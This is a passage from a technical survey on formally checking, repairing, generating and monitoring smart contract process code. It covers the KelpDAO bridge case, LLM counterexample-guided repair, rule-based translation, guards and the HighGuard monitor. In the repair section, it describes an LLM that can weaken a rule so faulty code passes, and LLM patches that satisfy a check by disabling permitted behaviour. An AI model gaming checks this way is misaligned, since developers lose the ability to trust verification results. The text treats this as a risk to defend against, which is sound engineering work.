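The intended rule is easy to write in past-time LTL as G(release → O deposit), where `deposit` means that someone gave up tokens on the other chain. The contract can enforce only a weaker rule, that every release follows a signed message. In a model where the verifier signs only true messages, the two rules are equivalent and a checker would prove both. If the model allows the verifier to sign a false message, the checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the verifier signs one and the contract releases the tokens. If the bridge requires two verifiers to sign and at most one of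 them can fail, the intended rule holds again.

Runtime Verification, which sells formal modelling, argues in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that a model of this kind would have revealed the danger before launch. It would have if someone had thought to include a dishonest verifier. The model would also depend on a new assumption that two verifiers fail independently, which would be false if both read from the same altered servers.

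The companies disagree about who chose the single verifier. LayerZero Labs reports that KelpDAO had changed its setting from two required verifiers to one. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026) reports KelpDAO's reply that one verifier was LayerZero's default. KelpDAO also said that LayerZero had approved the setting, according to the news site The Defiant.

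If LayerZero's account is right, a proof for two verifiers would have stopped applying when KelpDAO changed the setting, even though the contract's code had not changed. A developer who relies on such a proof has to treat the configuration as part of the model and rerun the check whenever it changes. LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign for any bridge where it would be the only required verifier.

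## Repairing, generating and monitoring process code

When a model checker reports a violation, a developer can fix the code by hand, or give the counterexample to an LLM and run the checker again on its patch. Other methods don't rely on an LLM to get the order of steps right. A conventional program can translate a process model into code by fixed rules, and a monitor can report or block forbidden calls once the contract is running.

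### Returning the counterexample to the LLM

In counterexample-guided repair, the LLM receives the code, the broken rule and the counterexample, and proposes a patch. The checker then searches the patched code for violations and returns any new counterexample to the LLM. This repeats until every rule holds or the allotted rounds run out.

For the faulty escrow, the LLM would receive R3 and the trace `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm`. The last call succeeded on an order that was already refunded, so the obvious patch is to add `require(!refunded)` to `confirm`. But other patches also block this trace:

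| Patch | R3 | R2, if available refunds happen | Release stays possible until a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| `confirm` requires "not refunded" | holds | holds | holds |
| `refund` requires "not shipped" | holds | fails | holds |
| `refund` always reverts | holds | fails | holds |
| `confirm` always reverts | holds | holds | fails |

A checker given only R3 accepts all four patches. The second and third stop buyers from returning goods, and the fourth stops sellers from ever being paid. The checker needs both R2 and the possibility property to reject all three. Ordinary tests would also reject them, because each breaks a permitted trace, either `pay`, `ship`, `refund` or `pay`, `ship`, `confirm`. Running permitted traces is a good way to find excessive checks, though it can't reveal missing ones.

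*Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports LLM-written security fixes that broke intended functions, often by restricting behaviour too much. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the bounded model checker of that name, cautions that an accepted repair is guaranteed to satisfy only the checked property, and only within the search bound.

If the checker searched a separate model of the code, the repair has to change the model as well as the code. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a system in which an LLM writes C code, a model of it and a mapping between the two, and updates all three after a counterexample.

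### Measured gains from repair

Most of the recent measurements come from hardware design, where rules often state what must happen one or more clock cycles later. Das, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, planted 59 single-line bugs in six modules of an open-source processor. The first prompt gave GPT-5.5 only the faulty block of code. If the model checker JasperGold still found violations in the patched code, GPT-5.5 tried again with the failing rules in the prompt. It fixed 28 bugs from the code alone and another 30 with the rules. When two modules each had eight bugs at once, it fixed 15 of the 16.

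The prompts listed the failing rules but not the traces that broke them, so the result doesn't show what counterexamples add. Some of the gain may also come from having a second try, since GPT-5.5 never got a second try without seeing the failing rules. Every planted bug broke at least one rule, which may not be true of real bugs.

In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, Tran (2026) did return the traces to the model, the older GPT-4o, and set a stricter standard for repairs. A repair passed only if k-induction proved every rule and a second check, which guards against patches that disable behaviour, showed that certain situations could still occur. Only one of six designs passed, a small arithmetic unit that needed a single character changed. In a data queue and a serial transmitter, GPT-4o couldn't fix faults that spanned several clock cycles, even in ten rounds. In a bus interface,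 satisfying one rule could break another. The repair to a counter was correct, but the second check rejected it because the counter takes about 256 steps to reach its highest value and the search stopped earlier.

GPT-4o is far behind current models, which may not share its failures on multi-step faults. Tran also found that the open-source tool Yosys silently dropped rules attached from a module in a separate file, so faulty designs passed. A better LLM wouldn't solve this problem, but a developer can guard against it by first confirming that the checker rejects the unrepaired code.

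*Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (Al Rahat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to process rules. OpenID Connect is a protocol that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. In one example, based on a flaw in a Java library, the code accepts unsigned login tokens without checking that the client asked for them. This is a missing check, like the escrow's fault.

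Their tool, AuthFix, has an LLM mark suspicious lines, then fills them with candidate expressions. It translates each candidate program into a Petri net and checks it against a net the researchers built by hand from the official standard. It uses counterexamples to guide the next candidates. AuthFix produced correct patches for 17 of 23 real bugs, and 71.4% of its patches were equivalent to the developers' own. Building the specification by hand is easier to justify here than for an escrow, because many libraries implement the same standard.

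These loops all assume that the rules are right. If a rule is wrong, the LLM may damage correct code to satisfy it. But an LLM that is allowed to edit the rules can make faulty code pass, for example by weakening R3 to "never both released and refunded, unless shipped". In *FormalFixer*, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested repair on circuits with bugs in both the code and the rules. Their system treats the original English specification as the authority. It adds clarifications, repairs the rules to match, and then repairs the code using counterexamples.

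With the model GLM-4.7 and up to five attempts, both code and rules ended up correct in 89% of cases in a set of 38 and 84% in a set of 875. Without the clarifications, and with rules and code edited in a single step, the rates were 63% and 75%. The results for first attempts on the smaller set show which change mattered more:

| | Rules and code edited separately | Edited together |
|---|---|---|
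| With clarifications | 30 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Without clarifications | 24 of 38 | 16 of 38 |

Clarifying the specification helped only when the system also kept the two kinds of edit apart.

### Translating a process model by rule

If a complete process diagram exists, an LLM isn't needed to write the code that enforces the order of steps. Chorpiler, the generator that Stiehle and colleagues used to produce their test traces, can translate the diagram into that code. It simplifies the diagram's Petri net and writes a contract that stores the token positions as the bits of one number.

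The escrow has only one token, which moves from "new" to "paid", then to "shipped" or "closed". In outline, a generated `confirm` could look like this:

```solidity
function confirm() public {
    require(msg.sender == buyer);
    require(marking == SHIPPED);
    marking = CLOSED;
}
```

A refund also moves the token to "closed", so `confirm` reverts afterwards. The double payout can't occur, and preventing it doesn't require a separate line about refunds that someone could forget.

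The translator always produces the same contract from the same diagram. A mistake in the translator can affect every contract it generates, so one careful review of it benefits them all. Analysts can also check the diagram before translating it. *Smart Contract Generation for Inter-Organizational Process Collaboration* (2023) converts a BPMN diagram into a formal model, model-checks it, and generates Solidity from the checked model. VeriSolid likewise generates code from a verified state machine.

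One objection to using an LLM is that, given a complete process model, it can only add errors that a deterministic translator wouldn't make. Stiehle and colleagues' benchmark included only diagrams that Chorpiler could translate, so a deterministic alternative existed for every process on which the LLMs made errors.

But complete models are uncommon, and researchers had to add the conditions for choosing between branches even to the diagrams in that benchmark. The supported notation is also limited. The early method of this kind in *Optimized Execution of Business Processes on Blockchain* (2016) left out timers and subprocesses. Chorpiler's listed features include nested choreographies and loops but not timers, which an escrow with a 30-day deadline would need.

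Some features lie outside the process model. The generated `confirm` above sends no money, because the diagram contains no prices. Someone has to add the transfer, and an LLM that adds it can get the amount or the recipient wrong.

Supporting a new platform also means extending the translator. In *The Cost of Executing Business Processes on Next-Generation Blockchains*, Stiehle and Weber (2024) extended Chorpiler to Algorand, a blockchain with its own contract language and a different way of charging for storage. They had to add an intermediate layer to the translator and work out how to store the process state cheaply.

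These replies justify using an LLM alongside a translator, but not in place of one. Stiehle and colleagues suggest having LLMs propose new translation rules and templates, which people vet before adding them to the tool. The tool's output is then deterministic.

### A state machine between the request and the code

A developer who has only an English description can ask an LLM to write the process model first. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM-based Smart Contract Generation with Finite State Machine*, built a system called FSM-SCG that works this way:

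1. An LLM turns the description into a state machine that lists the contract's states, variables, functions and events.
2. A program checks that every transition uses defined states and triggers, and that every state is reachable.
3. The LLM writes Solidity from the state machine.
4. The compiler and Slither, a tool that looks for known security flaws, return their findings to the LLM for one round of corrections each.

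Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, they measured the effect of each part:

| Method | Contracts that compile | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 36.9% | 7.44 |
| State machine only | 49.3% | 6.05 |
| State machine and feedback | 71.3% | 4.25 |
| State machine and fine-tuning | 91.3% | 3.11 |
| All three | 95.1% | 2.36 |

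The state machine helped, but feedback and fine-tuning helped more. The risk score weights each flaw that Slither finds by severity and confidence, and a contract that doesn't compile gets a score of 10. Part of the apparent gain in security therefore comes from more contracts compiling.

Neither measure shows whether a contract follows its state machine. The faulty escrow compiles, and its missing condition is specific to the escrow process, so a search for known flaws would probably miss it. The check in step 2 also oddly requires the state graph to contain loops. Read literally, this requirement would reject the correct escrow, in which no order returns to an earlier state.

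Luo and colleagues use the state machine only to guide generation, but it could also be valuable as a specification. A model checker could check it against R3 before the LLM writes any Solidity, and a tester could derive a W-method test suite from it afterwards.

### Guards inside the contract

A guard checks a rule while the contract runs and reverts any call that breaks it. In Solidity, a developer can attach this modifier to every public function:

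```solidity
modifier guardR3() {
    _;
    require(!(released && refunded));
}
```

The underscore stands for the function's own code, so the check runs last. In the faulty escrow, the fourth call sets `released` and sends the price before the check fails. The call then reverts, which undoes both the payment and the flag.

This guard also stops the reentrancy attack that gets past the `require` lines, in which the buyer calls `confirm` during a refund. When the refund finishes, both flags are true, so the refund reverts and undoes the `confirm` call made during it.

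The modifier relies on the LLM's code to set the flags correctly, and low-level assembly could end a call before the check. A stronger design keeps the money in a second contract that a person has written, with only one function that can send it:

```solidity
function payOut(uint id, address payable to) external {
    require(msg.sender == escrow);
    require(!settled[id]);
    settled[id] = true;
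    to.transfer(price);
}
```

Nothing sets `settled` back to false, so each order can have at most one payout, and the money is never both released and refunded, whatever the LLM wrote in the escrow contract. This also prevents the repeated payouts to a seller that R3 allows. It doesn't ensure that the right person gets the money or that anyone paid for the order, so a real version would also record deposits and recipients.

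No guard can enforce R2 in the same way, because a guard can make a call fail but can't make a missing call happen. Delvecchio and colleagues point out that a contract runs only when a transaction calls it. If everyone stops calling, the guard doesn't run either.

A developer can make the call more likely by letting anyone trigger an overdue refund for a small reward, or by having the contract settle an overdue order whenever someone pays for a new one. Both depend on somebody calling the contract, so R2 still needs a fairness assumption.

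### Monitoring from outside with HighGuard

HighGuard checks transactions outside the blockchain. The developer supplies a DCR graph and a mapping from the contract's functions to the graph's events. HighGuard reads transactions as they join the chain, translates them into events, and reports any that the graph forbids. In the escrow, the graph excludes `confirm` after `refund`, so HighGuard would flag the second payout.

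Eshghie and colleagues tested it with 54 exploits, two of which attacked an exchange spanning two blockchains. It detected all 54 with no false alarms. The researchers had written the graphs and planted the flaws themselves, so the test shows that the method works with an accurate graph, but not how often developers produce one.

HighGuard reports a violation only after the transaction has gone through. The alert helps only if someone can respond, for instance by pausing the contract, and a thief who fits many payouts into one transaction could empty the contract before anyone does. For R2, a DCR graph can give the response `pay` •→ `confirm` a deadline so that a monitor can report an overdue order, but someone still has to settle it.

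### Gas and delay

HighGuard adds no gas cost because it runs on an ordinary server, while a guard makes each call more expensive. According to Stiehle and Weber, an Ethereum transaction starts at 21,000 gas, and every operation adds to that, including the guard's reads and writes of stored data. Calling a second contract for the payout adds more. On Algorand, most calls have the same minimum fee up to a limit on computation, so a short guard would often be free. The advantage of a guard is that it acts within the call, before any loss becomes final.

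Saving gas has also been a goal in rule-based generation, and one way to do it is to pack the process state into bits. *Interpreted Execution of Business Process Models on Blockchain* (2019) instead uses one general contract that reads process models as data. Deploying that contract takes about 3.4 million gas, as much as the basic charge for 160 transactions. In the experiments, it then used less gas to run processes than contracts generated by Caterpillar, an earlier compiler.

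Repairing code before deployment uses no gas. Tran's successful repairs took an average of 16.5 seconds, and JasperGold took at most about 1.3 seconds per module in Das and colleagues' experiment. Either process could take far longer on a larger program, or never finish.

### What each method requires people to trust

| Method | R3 | R2 | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and recheck | proved for the model | proved under a fairness assumption | the rules, the model, the assumptions and the checker |
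| Translation by rule | holds if the diagram satisfies it | needs a fairness assumption | the diagram, the translator and any code added later |
| Guard | enforced on every call | can't be enforced | the rule, the guard's code and the absence of any way around it |
| HighGuard | violations reported afterwards | overdue orders reported, if the graph has a deadline | the graph, the mapping, the server and whoever responds to alerts |

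None of these methods requires trusting the LLM that wrote the escrow's functions, as long as people supply everything in the last column. That changes if an LLM also writes the rule, the diagram or the guard. A developer with little time for review should therefore start with the `payOut` function, whose few lines protect against double payment even if nobody reads the rest of the contract.
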